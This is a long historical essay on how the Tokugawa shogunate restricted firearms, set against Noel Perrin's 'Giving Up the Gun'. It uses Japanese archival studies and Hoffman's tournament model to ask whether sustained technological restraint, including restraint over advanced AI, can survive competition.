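# Tokugawa Japan's restriction of firearms and other cases of sustained technological restraint

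## What counts as giving up a technology

Tokugawa Japan, which military rulers governed from 1603 to 1868, is the usual example of a society that had a powerful weapon, the gun, and put it aside. Most English-speaking readers learned the story from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), a short book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. It argues that the Japanese mastered firearms within a few decades of first seeing them, turned back to the sword after 1637, and stayed with it for more than two hundred years. Perrin took this as proof that people can give up a weapon they already have. Historians who work in the Japanese archives reject much of his story, but the question he raised does not depend on it. Can a society, a government or a company keep declining a technology that others want when a competitor may pick it up?

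### Perrin's Japan

Japan was in civil war for more than a century before its unification. Lords called daimyo each held a territory, or domain, and fought their neighbours with armies led by samurai, the hereditary warrior class. In 1543 two Portuguese came ashore with two matchlocks, guns fired by a smouldering cord, and a Japanese noble bought both. According to Perrin's figures, repeated in *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979), a review of his book for Dartmouth's alumni magazine, one side had 10,000 gunners in a battle in 1575, and the force that invaded Korea some twenty years later had 40,000. Perrin thought the Japanese of that time probably surpassed every European nation in the number and quality of their guns and in their skill with them, and were behind only in artillery.

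The warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi unified Japan late in the sixteenth century. Tokugawa Ieyasu then won the battle of Sekigahara in 1600 and became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603. According to *The Gion Shrine Problem* (2018), a study of a Japanese geometry puzzle with a chapter on the period, Ieyasu banned Christianity and his grandson Iemitsu limited European trade to the Dutch. The Tokugawa government, or shogunate, faced few serious revolts. One of them, the Amakusa uprising, began in 1637, the year from which Perrin dated the turn away from guns. American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853 and pressed Japan to open to foreigners. In 1868 the shogunate fell, and the new Meiji central government replaced it.

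Perrin attributed Japan's move away from guns mainly to the samurai, who had spent their lives on the sword, the bow and the spear, while a farmer with a gun could kill even the best of them. According to Rain's *Giving Up the Bomb*, a magazine review, Ieyasu brought the making and buying of guns under his own control, ordered fewer and fewer, and went on paying gunsmiths who had nothing to make. Nobody passed a law against guns, and Kirkus Reviews (1979) expected readers to be especially struck that they had in effect disappeared "without ever being officially proscribed."

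An essay on the Nippon Foundation's library site lists three further motives that Perrin offered. The Japanese wanted to restore a code of ethics that guns had undermined, they despised a Western culture that they associated with guns, Christianity and commerce, and foreigners had come to regard Japan as too strong to invade. The last motive may limit the lesson Perrin drew. If the Japanese could do without guns because nobody was going to attack them, their example is useful mainly to countries that are equally safe from attack.

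### Who took the story up

Perrin had nuclear weapons in mind from the start. He had served in the Korean War, and the Nippon Foundation essay traces the book to his discovery there that a Japanese army with guns had reached the Chinese border centuries before the Americans did. He recommended Japan's experiment as a model for a world trying to control the bomb, but cautioned, in words Rain quotes, that the case was "no exact analogy" to the nuclear dilemma. The magazine's reviewer nevertheless paired the book with *The Dangers of Nuclear War*, a collection by scientists, officers and policy designers, and advised people to read Perrin first because he would make disarmament conceivable. The appeal was his view of progress in general, as "something we can guide, and direct, and even stop."

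Watt liked Perrin's story but doubted that it showed technology to be controllable, because the return to the sword happened during a long peace in a feudal society closed to outsiders. He raised this objection in November 1979, within months of the book's publication, and later critics who accept Perrin's facts have mostly elaborated on it.

The second audience was Americans arguing over gun control, and both sides have used the story. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) traces how. Michael Ashkenazi, a researcher at a conflict-studies centre in Bonn, discussed Japan in 2012 under a heading that called its gun-control programme the most successful. David Hemenway, a health-policy professor at Harvard, wrote that Japan gave up the gun for three centuries. Iain Overton, who runs a London charity concerned with armed violence, told the BBC in 2017 that rewards for handing in guns as early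 as 1685 had laid the foundation for modern Japanese attitudes to guns. David Kopel, a gun-rights advocate and member of the National Rifle Association, argues from the same facts that the rulers could disarm the population because Japan was an isolated island under a harsh dictatorship, so a democracy neither can nor should copy them. The two camps disagree about whether Japan's example applies elsewhere, but both accept that the guns disappeared. The evidence Enomoto collects from Japanese historians suggests that villagers and samurai both kept them.

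More recently, the story has appeared in writing about artificial intelligence. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas on whether the world could hold back from advanced AI, includes "a 250-year Tokugawa Shogunate firearms ban" in a long list of technologies that somebody delayed or abandoned. Maas wants to show that such cases are more common than pessimists suppose. The Japanese example takes up half a line, and his argument doesn't depend on it, but the phrase goes further than Perrin's account, in which there was no ban. The stated duration has also shifted, from "over 200 years" in Kirkus to "nearly 300" in Watt, which is longer than the shogunate lasted.

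### Restraint and its look-alikes

Technological restraint is a sustained decision not to build, spread or use an available technology that someone wants. Maas defines it more narrowly in his Verfassungsblog essay, as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely. The broader definition includes pauses and decisions that a later ruler reversed, provided that somebody kept to them for a while despite real temptation. It excludes cases where the technology was unavailable or nobody wanted it.

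People sometimes give up a technology because they no longer want it. In *Noel Perrin's book Giving Up the Gun* (estcrh, 2016), a discussion thread among collectors of Japanese arms, contributor Peter Bleed read the Tokugawa case this way. He argued that guns had solved a practical problem, which changed once the wars were over, so the Japanese no longer needed guns as they had before. A forum post is weak evidence, but if Bleed is right, there is little restraint to explain, just as there is none in a city selling its horse-drawn fire engines. However, demand for guns varied within Japan. A lord who expected no battles might let his armoury rust, while a farmer with boars in his rice wanted a gun as much as ever.

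Other technologies fail to appear because they do not work or are too expensive. Maas concedes on Verfassungsblog that this was apparently the reason in some of his own cases, and that nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned over cost as well as fears about risk. He worries more about the opposite mistake. When a state turns down a strategic weapon, people looking back tend to assume that its experts knew the weapon was hopeless and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it, so they mistake real restraint for good engineering judgement. Identifying restraint therefore requires establishing what the decision-makers believed at the time, regardless of whether the technology would have worked.

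Losing a technology by accident is different from giving it up. Jared Diamond uses the example of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia about 10,000 years ago. According to his *How to Organize a Rich and Successful Group* (2000), some 4,000 people lived there without outside contact until 1642, and bone tools disappear from the archaeological record about 3,000 years ago. The Tasmanians probably forgot how to make them. According to a reader's summary of another Diamond article, *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, people forget a technique unless they keep practising and teaching it. Archaeologists can date the last bone tool, but the absence of later ones is not evidence that anyone decided to stop making them. Diamond nonetheless lists Japan's guns with the Tasmanian tools as things that isolated societies lost. The two don't belong together, because by his own account the samurai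 deliberately cut back gun-making by gradually restricting licences.

Finally, a ruling group may keep a technology for itself. In 1588 Toyotomi ordered villagers to surrender their swords, bows, spears and guns. Enomoto argues that in practice the order mainly governed who could carry swords, and that its purpose was to distinguish samurai from everyone else. In 1876 the Meiji government similarly limited the open carrying of swords to soldiers, police and other authorised people. Japan did not give up the sword on either occasion. A ruler who disarms his subjects but keeps his own men armed stops a weapon from spreading but gives up nothing himself. Refusing to spread a technology counts as restraint when the holder gives something up by refusing, such as a sale to a willing buyer.

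A single case can combine several of these. The Tokugawa case could turn out to involve a government monopoly on guns, a market that shrank in peacetime, and some deliberate restraint.

### The insulation claim

Kopel's description of Japan as an isolated island and Watt's description of it as a closed nation both suggest that Japan could safely restrict firearms because no rival was in a position to punish it. An actor is insulated when no rival can exploit its restraint, whether because of distance, a lack of rivals, a large lead or a protector. The insulation claim is that restraint lasts only while the actor is insulated.

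Diamond says the loss of the gun was "possible only in Japan because of its isolation." According to him, some European princes also banned firearms, but either a neighbour who had kept his guns conquered them, or they saw their mistake and bought guns from a neighbour. Diamond does not distinguish these two mechanisms. In the first, a competitor removes the actor that gave up the technology. In the second, the actor survives and changes its mind, much as the Pacific islanders in *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* killed their pigs, regretted it and bought new ones from other islands. The second mechanism requires no enemy, only a neighbour who still has the technology.

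The passage is weak evidence. Diamond doesn't name the prince or date the ban. He also says Perry reached Japan in the 1840s and found no guns there, but Perry came in 1853 and, on Enomoto's evidence, the country had plenty. Diamond's logic might still hold, and it has a stronger and a weaker version that are easy to confuse.

In the strong form of the claim, lasting restraint is impossible without insulation, because rivals will eventually conquer, outcompete or convert whoever holds back. In the weak form, rivals only increase the disadvantages of restraint. An actor may accept those disadvantages because it fears the technology or because an agreement has reduced them, or it may find them too great and give in. A single clear case of lasting restraint by an actor whose rivals could have profited from it would disprove the strong form but not the weak one. Testing the weak form requires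 comparing cases to see whether restraint was briefer or narrower where competition was stronger.

Defenders of the strong form can also easily make it impossible to disprove. If an actor holds back for a century and comes to no harm, they can always say that it must have been insulated. The claim can be tested only if insulation is judged by what rivals had at the time, such as ships, armies, money and know-how, without looking at how things turned out.

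For AI, the choice between the two forms has practical consequences. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas describes the pessimists' argument that military and economic competition gives everyone a motive to build powerful systems even at some risk, and that a developer who stops merely leaves the field to a less scrupulous one. This is the strong form, or close to it, and Maas thinks it too gloomy. Others doubt that a lead would protect anyone for long. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars use the history of the atomic bomb, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's point that the secrets of the wartime bomb programme leaked. Even with security like that at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb, Ord expects the key ideas behind advanced AI to get out and rival teams to stay close behind, which would leave the leader little time for safety work.

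### Five questions for each case

Five questions separate restraint from its look-alikes and show which form of the insulation claim a case bears on.

1. Was the technology available? The actor must have had it, or been able to get it at a price it could meet. Japan around 1600 plainly qualifies.

2. Did anyone still want it? Demand can fall to nothing without any decision. It matters whose demand it was, since rulers, soldiers and farmers may want different things from the same object.

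3. Did a decision hold it back? A law is the obvious sign, but an order book that somebody deliberately shrinks would do as well, so the missing ban in Perrin's account does not settle the matter. The decision also has to bind the people who made it.

4. Could rivals exploit the restraint? A rival who lacks the means to reach the actor cannot, and neither can one who is held back in the same way.

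5. How did it end, if it did? Conquest, or a hurried rearmament at the sight of a stronger enemy, supports the insulation claim. A new ruler with different tastes does not. In Perrin's version the end came with Perry, whose warships convinced the Japanese that they needed guns again. That would make a very good case for the claim, if the shogunate had in fact let its guns go.

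## How the Tokugawa shogunate controlled guns

The shogunate never gave up its guns. It kept its own arsenals, required lords to hold guns ready in case it went to war, and licensed villagers to own thousands more. Over two and a half centuries it also issued many rules about who could make guns, who could own them and what they could shoot. The rules changed from one shogun to the next, domains applied them differently, and officials often ignored violations, so the text of a law is a poor guide to what happened in villages.

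### The sword hunt of 1588

The first of these laws, Toyotomi Hideyoshi's order of 1588, is older than the shogunate. Its first article includes guns, but Enomoto points out that the second mentions only swords and short swords, and the men who carried out the order seem to have followed the second. Their list of weapons collected in Kaga province, on the Sea of Japan coast, has 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords, 160 spears and no guns. In 1590 collectors near Osaka took nearly 3,000 blades and 26 guns.

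*猟師鉄砲の地域格差*, Murakami's study of hunters' guns in northern Japan, reports that the historian Fujiki Hisashi searched records from the same coast and elsewhere and found hardly any trace of confiscated guns. In some cases, officials collected spears and guns and then gave them back. A list without guns could also mean that the villagers had none or had hidden them. But Enomoto cites other orders from these years that let villagers keep guns for use against boars, deer, bears, monkeys and birds. In three areas near Toyotomi's castle, the government banned shooting but not ownership, so it evidently knew about the guns and tolerated them.

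### Gunsmiths on a government payroll

Tokugawa Ieyasu began in 1607 by taking control of the gunsmiths of Kunitomo, a village near Nagahama in central Japan. They could no longer travel to other provinces, teach their methods to outsiders or sell a gun without first reporting the sale to Edo (now Tokyo), the seat of the shogunate. A gun magistrate enforced these rules. As orders fell, some smiths turned to making swords or tools, and others left for Sakai, a port near Osaka that also had a gun trade. The shogunate then paid the smiths a stipend whether or not they made anything, since a smith with a steady income had less reason to sell guns on the side. Around 1625 four master families and forty ordinary ones worked under this arrangement, and by 1632 magistrates also supervised gunpowder and ammunition.

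Sakai made thousands of guns a year in the 1650s, which contradicts accounts that describe a state monopoly with Kunitomo as the only place in Japan where anyone could legally make a gun. The shogunate did limit which customers both places could serve. Kunitomo's smiths did not get permission to take private commissions until 1731, and Sakai's did not until 1746. By then smiths in the domains had taken over much of the local trade.

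The rules of 1607 look like a precaution against the lords. Ieyasu had won power in battle only seven years earlier, and several of the lords he had defeated still ruled large domains in the west. Later, guards on the roads to Edo checked travellers for guns being brought into the city and for lords' wives trying to leave, because the lords had to keep their wives and heirs there as hostages. Perrin explained the restrictions on gunsmiths mainly by the samurai's attachment to the sword, but the shogunate had just come through a civil war and feared another, which was reason enough to watch who was buying guns.

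### Licences around Edo

When the wars ended, many low-ranking soldiers took their guns home to their villages. In the Kantō, the plain around Edo, the shogunate worried that masterless samurai and robbers might get hold of these guns. In 1657 it ordered officials in its Kantō lands to confiscate village guns or regulate them. Villagers could have guns only to drive animals off their crops or to hunt in the mountains. A stricter order in 1662 (1661 in some accounts) allowed only hunters to own guns.

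Ando's (2023) study of gun surveys in the Kaga domain, *加賀藩領における鉄砲改めと狩猟・鳥獣害*, summarises the main research on these rules. The historian Takei Koichi, who has studied the Kantō most closely, treats them as a measure against robbers. The shogunate moved slowly, however. Takei dates its gun inspection office to the 1660s, but another dating puts it as late as 1687, and Ando dates the first real inspection to 1676. Murakami adds that in 1676 the shogunate also allowed guns in mountain villages that needed a hunter. Licensing may even have led people to declare guns they had kept hidden, since the number of registered guns peaked in 1666 and 1667.

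### The national survey of 1687

Tokugawa Tsunayoshi, the fifth shogun, ruled from 1680 to 1709 and is best known for his "laws of compassion", which punished people for mistreating animals, especially dogs. In 1685 he forbade anyone to fire a gun without the local lord's permission. In the twelfth month of 1687 he ordered every domain to count the guns in its villages and sort them into three categories, which became standard in gun licences.

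The first kind was the scaring gun, which a farmer fired with powder and no ball to drive animals away from his crops. The second was the self-defence gun, allowed for people living in dangerous places, and the third was the hunting gun, allowed for people who lived by hunting. Both of these fired a ball. If an owner used any of these guns for a crime, the village headman and the owner's five-household group, neighbours who answered for one another's conduct, shared the guilt.

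In the Matsumoto domain, in the mountains of central Japan, officials inspected 1,040 village guns. They allowed 439 for scaring animals, 87 for hunting and 14 for self-defence, and confiscated the other 500. This left the villagers with more than twice as many guns as the domain's samurai, who had about 200. Two larger domains, Owari and Kishū, probably let their villagers keep close to nine guns in every ten. One published version lists 2,780 guns licensed and 3,080 confiscated in Owari, and 6,994 licensed and 8,013 confiscated in Kishū. The "confiscated" figures are probably overall totals, because each is a little larger than the licensed figure.

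Sendai, a large domain in the north-east, took even fewer. Murakami gives 3,813 guns in 435 villages in 1689, of which officials removed 171. He notes that he could not find the total in the manuscript that is supposed to contain it, but another document lists 3,802 hunters' guns in Sendai in 1756, which supports the order of magnitude. Aizu, further south, confiscated 361 guns in 1688 and another 315 in 1732, and left 277 with hunters. In Hirosaki, at the northern tip of the main island, Murakami found only five hunters with guns between 1688 and 1736. Domain size doesn't explain these differences, and he attributes them to what each lord's government thought a hunter's gun was for.

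Historians disagree about what Tsunayoshi wanted, and Ando sets out their positions. Tsukamoto Manabu, who first drew attention to village guns as farm tools, argued that the survey amounted to a limited disarmament of the people. Nesaki Mitsuo rejects the word "disarmament" and argues that the survey belonged to the laws of compassion and was meant to stop cruel killing. Takei argues that the earlier Kantō rules were aimed at robbers, while Tsunayoshi's concerned animals. The text of the order supports Nesaki and Takei, since it rationed live ammunition most tightly. A shogun who wanted to disarm the villages would probably not have accepted a return like Sendai's. But where a lord chose to read the order strictly, the effect was much as Tsukamoto describes.

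### Kaga's 109 guns

Kaga, the richest domain in Japan, came to interpret the order of 1687 strictly. Its lords had been fairly relaxed about guns until then. They had banned shooting on the Noto peninsula before 1617 but confiscated nothing, and between 1646 and 1656 they gave villages and headmen 52 guns, some with ammunition, for use against bears, monkeys, boars and deer. One headman received a gun so that his son could learn to shoot. When the order arrived, Kaga's officials at first only counted the guns. In November 1688, for reasons Ando could not establish, they confiscated every gun the domain had not issued or approved. By his count, this left 109 guns in the villages of three provinces.

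In 1689 the shogunate eased the rules to let farmers use live ammunition against boars, deer and wolves for a fixed number of days, if they gave notice first and buried whatever they killed. The Kaga domain asked the shogunate's inspectors, among other things, whether this included monkeys. The inspectors replied that farmers should try blank shots first and could then shoot a few animals, and that hunters could continue as before. Kaga nevertheless stopped its hunters from shooting until 1695, and sent foot soldiers to hunt the wolves.

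Tsunayoshi died in January 1709, and by April farmers in Kaga could load their guns again. From 1717, only the Kantō still had to report to the shogunate. In 1722 Yoshimune, the eighth shogun, told local officials to treat scaring guns as hunting guns, which allowed live ammunition. His government also encouraged villages to request as many guns as they needed to protect their crops.

Kaga still had its ledger, and by 1750 it also had a plague of boars. Villagers in the west of the domain had tried bamboo horns and drums until the boars stopped minding the noise, and then sat up all night in huts to guard the rice. The foot soldiers whom the domain sent could not hit animals that hid in the undergrowth. Local officials wanted to give the villages guns, but their superiors would not let the total rise. So the officials went through the old list and found that fire had destroyed two of its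 guns and that the domain had never delivered four others. They could therefore hand out a few guns without exceeding the total, and their superiors agreed to four. (The list was supposed to contain 110 guns, but somebody had added it up wrongly.)

After that the system broke down. Kaga gave 35 guns to villages in Noto in 1772, and by the early nineteenth century one of its districts had 121 guns and another 235. People bought and sold them without reporting it, and in 1835 the domain had to start again with a new survey. The domain guarded gunpowder more closely. In 1774 its lord approved issuing powder for use against boars and deer, but cut the amount because military needs came first. Two years later his officials tried a cheaper method and paid a bounty in rice for every boar's tail. Villagers brought in thousands of tails, and the officials burned them and put up a memorial stone over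 the ashes.

The shogunate revived gun controls in the Kantō in the early nineteenth century because of armed gangs. Between 1805 and 1839 it issued new orders against unlicensed "hidden guns", and its inspectors found some in 498 villages. Owners who came forward could register their guns without punishment. Takei stresses that the shogunate was targeting outlaws, not trying to prevent peasant protest.

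### How a village held a gun

Officially, a farmer's gun belonged to his lord, who lent it for a season or a year. The licence was a wooden tag, which hunters also needed, although they usually owned their guns. The domain kept the register, and the village handled the rest of the administration. Enomoto cites a case in which a man asked to keep his gun for another year, but his neighbours thought him selfish and gave it to somebody they trusted. Villagers sealed unused guns, told the domain before they repaired or replaced one, and paid for the upkeep. In 1729 a gunsmith charged Sanbagawa, a village in the hills north-west of Edo, more than 11 gold coins for repairing 35 guns, seven of which had needed new barrels. According to Samurai Archives, a wiki that summarises the historian David Howell's research on village guns, a gun kept its licensed purpose when it passed to the next generation,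 and people did not generally think of using it for anything else.

In Sendai each hunter signed a pledge, and Murakami gives the terms of one from 1726. The hunter promised not to use the gun for any crime or lend it, even to a son or brother. He could not shoot for wages, change the gun's parts on his own, or hunt outside his village without asking. He had to hand back the gun and the tag if he moved away or grew too old or sick to hunt. His five-household group, the headman and the district headman also signed.

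Murakami doubts that the pledge had much force. In 1723 a sick farmer gave an unregistered gun to a younger man, who shot birds with it. The domain locked the farmer up for a few days and confined his relatives and neighbours to their houses. In 1752 a hunter's son took his father's gun and poached in the lord's own hunting ground. The officials on duty had let him off several times before. One hunter, told to present his gun for inspection, wrote to the headman that he had pawned it and suggested settling the matter privately, because the pawning would make the headman look bad too. Hunters often renewed their pledges by writing a new date on the old sheet.

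The rules probably still discouraged people from using guns for murder, even if nobody inspected the guns, because a whole village had to answer for each one.

### How far production fell

Sakai's smiths made 3,883 guns in 1653 and 2,483 in 1657. Two estimates of annual output in the Genroku era (1688 to 1704), about 500 guns and fewer than 50, are both attributed to the historian Udagawa Takehisa. The larger figure is more believable because Sakai still had 67 gunsmiths in 1695, compared with 82 at its peak, and they could hardly have made a living from fewer than 50 guns a year between them. By 1715 only about twenty smiths remained.

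Olof Lidin's *Tanegashima* (2002) puts the output of Sakai's smiths at 290 guns a year in the 1620s and 2,500 in the 1660s. Conlan (2003), reviewing the book, complains that Lidin puts too much faith in chronicles that glorify the families they describe. That is a reason to treat his numbers with caution, though they fit the other figures.

The Kunitomo figures are harder to use because they could be either totals or annual figures. They put production at 53 large and 334 small matchlocks between 1625 and 1673, and at 34 large and 250 small ones between 1706 and 1714. If these are totals, production rose from about eight guns a year to more than thirty. Writers quote them as evidence of decline, but production fell only if they are annual figures, and then by only about a quarter.

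Gunmaking still clearly declined. The two sharpest falls came at the end of the 1660s and early 1670s, after the Kantō rules, and around 1700, after Tsunayoshi extended controls to the whole country. Peace had already reduced lords' need for guns, and the licences then made it slow and uncertain for villagers to buy one legally. Many smiths fell into debt while waiting for the shogunate to pay for guns it had ordered. But Sakai and Kunitomo were also losing business to smiths in the domains and to a secret trade that nobody counted, so their output fell more than output in Japan as a whole.

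Gunmaking continued under the shogunate. A 1689 town map of Sakai shows the house of the gunsmith Inoue Sekiemon (Yabuta 2023, *堺の刃物鍛冶と鉄炮鍛冶*). His family's papers run to more than 20,000 items, including a gun register from 1752 published in Yabuta (2024), *堺鉄炮鍛冶井上関右衛門家所蔵資料選「メーカーの銃砲史」１*. According to Murase's student thesis, *鉄砲の伝来と国友を中心とした伝播*, Kunitomo's smiths declined but kept working until the end of the Tokugawa period.

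### Lords and protesters

The strictest rule governed how people used their guns. In 1610 the shogunate forbade villagers to use bows, spears or guns in quarrels over land and water, and threatened to wipe out any village that disobeyed. Enomoto cites villages that owned hundreds of weapons between them but kept the peace for fear of this punishment. Villagers also had less need to fight because Toyotomi and then the Tokugawa had given them a way to settle such quarrels in court.

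Villagers and their lords observed a similar unwritten limit. Fujiki and Takei, on whom Enomoto draws, found that people who rose in protest against taxes or bad officials wanted to bargain with their lord and rarely meant to overthrow him. They fired guns to signal to one another and did not aim at people. Lords in turn didn't shoot at protesters. In the mid-eighteenth century the shogunate generally prohibited lords from firing on villagers unless the villagers had fired first or used guns themselves. Fujiki and Takei think lords held back mainly because a lord who shot his own farmers would have lost the standing that made them accept his rule, and less because they feared the shogunate.

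*貞享騒動とその時代* (Henmi, 2017) describes how, in October 1686, Tada Kasuke and others petitioned the Matsumoto domain for lower taxes, and within a day or two crowds from the surrounding villages were smashing up buildings in the castle town. The survey of the following year found more than a thousand guns in those villages, so the villagers could have armed themselves with guns.

The main exception was the uprising at Shimabara and Amakusa, in the south-west, in 1637 and 1638. Some 14,000 villagers rose against two lords, and both sides shot to kill. The government sent about 120,000 men with cannon and still had difficulty, perhaps because so many of the rebels had learned to shoot by hunting. Almost all of the rebels and their families died, an estimated 37,000 people. The lord Terazawa Katataka then took 324 guns and 1,450 swords from the few survivors in the part of the area he ruled.

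The events after this uprising are hard to reconcile with Perrin's view of it as the turning point. The shogunate removed Terazawa for failing to prevent the revolt. His replacement, Yamazaki Ieharu, gave the guns back as soon as he took office in 1639. In 1641 the lord of Kumamoto, just across the water, counted 2,173 guns in the villages of some of the main parts of his domain, up from 1,630 in 1634. He had also been fining farmers who went out without a short sword.

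This mutual restraint is the most direct evidence in the Tokugawa record on the insulation claim. Protesters and lords lived side by side, and each had guns that could have hurt the other. Neither was insulated, yet the rule mostly held for two centuries. It held partly because each side's restraint depended on the other's, and partly because the shogunate could ruin either side. Rivals not subject to such a power would have only their mutual restraint to rely on.

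### Samurai marksmen

The samurai did not despise the gun either. An early source for the idea that they did is the Jesuit Cosme de Torres, who wrote that the Japanese thought guns were "for cowards alone". Lauro (2012), in *Displaying Authority*, a thesis on guns in Tokugawa ceremony, rejects this as a description of the period. Torres also died in 1570, before the largest gun battles of the civil wars, so his remark is not evidence of what samurai thought under the Tokugawa.

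Lauro describes the gun as gaining prestige. Swords, bows and spears had centuries of tradition behind them and the gun had none, so from the 1590s samurai worked to create one. They made marksmanship a recognised martial art and opened schools to teach it. Between 1608 and 1621 eight schools produced 72 scrolls of instruction, and by the end of the period there were more than two hundred. Much of this was about rank, since a hunter could shoot as well as a samurai but had no master, lineage or secret scroll.

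Guns also appeared in the warrior class's public displays. From 1620 the shogun's New Year ceremonies included a ritual salvo. A painted screen shows the boy who would become the fourth shogun on his way to a shrine in 1642, with ten matchlocks in scarlet leather covers in his procession. In the 1820s a Dutch trader, Johannes van Overmeer Fischer, watched the governor of Nagasaki set out on a hunt with so many guns, their match cords already lit, that he wondered whether it was a hunting party or a military exercise. Lauro argues that such displays made the Tokugawa order visible to the people lining the road and to the lords who had to take part.

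The lords' military obligations are better evidence that they could fight with guns than parades are, since a parade shows little beyond possession. In 1633 the shogunate required the lord of Mibu, a small domain north of Edo, to keep 80 guns in store for its use in a war. It would have had no reason to do so if it had been giving up firearms.

### What is left of Perrin's argument

Most of this evidence comes from Fujiki, Tsukamoto, Takei and other historians who began publishing on village guns in the 1980s, after Perrin's book. Howell, writing in English, argued that rural people thought of guns as farm equipment for most of the period, and that this changed only from the 1840s, when villagers began to take up arms against gangs. Enomoto says this work leaves historians to explain why people so rarely shot one another even though guns were so common.

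The usual estimate, which Samurai Archives repeats, is that 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation nationwide at any one time. It is based on the size of the samurai population, so it may leave out a large part of the villagers' guns. The counts from Kishū, Owari, Sendai and Kumamoto alone come to about 17,000. These numbers contradict Perrin's claim that Japan became almost free of guns. His date of 1637 is also wrong, since Sakai's smiths had some of their best years in the 1650s.

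Perrin's account is partly right if it is read as being only about war. No army in Japan fought a battle with guns between 1638 and the last years of the shogunate, and Howell argues that villagers had stopped regarding the gun as a weapon. Perrin was also right about the idle gunsmiths and the absence of a general ban. But the guns farmers used to scare boars were much the same as the soldiers' guns of the civil wars, and samurai kept their own guns and practised with them. Nobody in Japan had to rediscover the gun, as Perrin's account implies they did.

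The shogunate restricted the supply of guns, the right to own them, and shooting at people. The first two limits were not self-restraint, because the shogunate could still order as many guns as it liked. The lords also accepted limits, but under compulsion, and because their neighbours were under the same compulsion, no lord could easily take advantage of another's obedience. Only the rule on shooting at protesters required restraint from the rulers themselves. They had enough guns and men to clear a castle town in an afternoon, but they mostly chose to negotiate.

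## Why Japanese guns stopped improving

In 1850 Japanese soldiers still fired their guns with a burning cord, as gunners had at Sekigahara in 1600. European armies had replaced these matchlocks by about 1700 with flintlocks, which strike their own spark. The Japanese knew of the alternatives. Dutch ships kept coming to Nagasaki, and according to a collector who posts as estcrh, some Japanese used other kinds of firearm, though most samurai kept the matchlock until they had no choice. This is only a forum post, but it fits the rest of the evidence.

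The gun laws alone cannot explain why Japanese guns stopped improving, since the shogun and the lords could still keep them. The people with the money and permission to buy guns did not ask for better ones, and historians explain this in several ways.

### The tournament model

The economic historian Philip Hoffman proposed a model in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012) that covers both the rapid spread of guns in sixteenth-century Japan and the standstill that followed. He adapted it from tournament models in labour economics, in which workers compete for a reward, such as a promotion, that only some of them can win. In his version, two rulers compete for a prize worth P, which might be territory, a throne or glory.

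A ruler who decides to fight first pays a fixed cost, b, to have a fighting force at all. He then chooses how much to spend on the war, which we can call z. Raising money is itself costly, because it takes tax collectors and bargains with powerful subjects, and sometimes provokes revolts. The cost to the ruler of raising one unit of spending is c. Ruler 1 is the one who raises money more cheaply, so c1 ≤ c2. Each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total spending. Ruler 1 can therefore expect to gain

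P × z1/(z1 + z2) − c1 × z1 − b

and the formula for ruler 2 has the same form. Each ruler keeps adding to his spending until one more unit would cost him as much as it adds to his expected winnings. For ruler 1 this happens when P × z2/(z1 + z2)² = c1, and for ruler 2 when P × z1/(z1 + z2)² = c2. Adding the two equations gives P/(z1 + z2) = c1 + c2, so total spending is

z1 + z2 = P/(c1 + c2).

Ruler 2's share of this, and so his chance of winning, is c1/(c1 + c2). Putting that back into his formula gives an expected gain of P × (c1/(c1 + c2))² − b. He fights only if this is at least zero, which means

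P ≥ b(1 + c2/c1)².

Ruler 1 has lower costs and a better chance of winning, so whenever it pays ruler 2 to fight, it pays ruler 1 too.

Weapons improve as a by-product of military spending, because soldiers and gunsmiths learn by doing. Each unit of spending is another chance for one of them to find a better lock, a stronger barrel or a faster drill, and this learning stops when there is no fighting.

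Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the fixed cost is 10. If both rulers can raise money at a cost of 1 per unit, they will fight as long as the prize is worth at least 40. Each spends 25, for a total of 50, and expects to gain 15. Now suppose that ruler 2's cost rises to 3 per unit. The prize would have to be worth 160 for him to fight, so he stays out. If he fought anyway, he would do best to spend 6.25, which would cost him 18.75 and give him a one-in-four chance of winning 100. After the fixed cost, he would lose 3.75 on average. Ruler 1 takes the prize unopposed, and total spending is zero.

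The table adds two more cases, both with a prize of 100.

| Situation | b | c1 | c2 | Prize needed for war | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rulers who raise money cheaply | 10 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 50 |
| One ruler much weaker | 10 | 1 | 3 | 160 | 0 |
| Equal rulers who raise money with difficulty | 10 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 10 |
| Equal rulers, but war is expensive to start | 30 | 1 | 1 | 120 | 0 |

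Whether two rulers fight depends on the fixed cost and on how their costs of raising taxes compare. The more it costs them to raise taxes, the less they spend and the less they learn. Two rulers who are equally bad at raising taxes will fight as readily as two who are equally good at it, but they will learn much less.

### Japan before and after unification

Before unification, Japan was close to the first row of the table. In *Guns and Government* (1995), a comparison of military change in Japan and Europe, Morillo treats the domains of the civil-war period as independent states that happened to share an emperor and a culture. Their lords fought for survival, and the number of domains fell steadily between 1477 and 1577. By the 1570s the largest domains were so strong that none of their lords had much chance of conquering all the others. The prize was large, the enemy was nearby and the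 main contestants were evenly matched, so the lords spent heavily and bought guns by the thousand.

In Hoffman's view, the Tokugawa victory ended the tournament, his term for the military competition between rulers that drives innovation, because nobody dared to challenge Japan's new ruler. He thinks Europe would also have had peace, and no more military innovation, if a single ruler had come to dominate it.

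The second row does not fit Japan exactly, because the domains kept their armies, and several large ones acting together might have been a match for the shogun. Morillo notes that lords of outlying domains played a key part in ending Tokugawa rule in the nineteenth century. For two centuries before that, the shogunate helped keep them at peace by holding their families hostage and through its power to take away their domains. In the model, these measures raise the fixed cost of starting a war. In the fourth row, tripling that cost is enough to keep two equal rulers at peace. The Tokugawa peace therefore depended partly on the shogunate keeping these measures in place.

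The model can also cover foreign invaders. A ruler who wanted to invade Japan needed a fleet that could carry an army there, which was a very high fixed cost for anyone in Europe. As long as that cost stayed high, the shogunate could ignore Europe's better guns.

### Fighting is not enough

Hoffman's first evidence for Europe is how often its rulers fought. Between 1550 and 1600, the principal European powers were at war 71% of the time on average. The figure had fallen to 29% by 1750 to 1800, but Japanese armies fought no battles in those fifty years.

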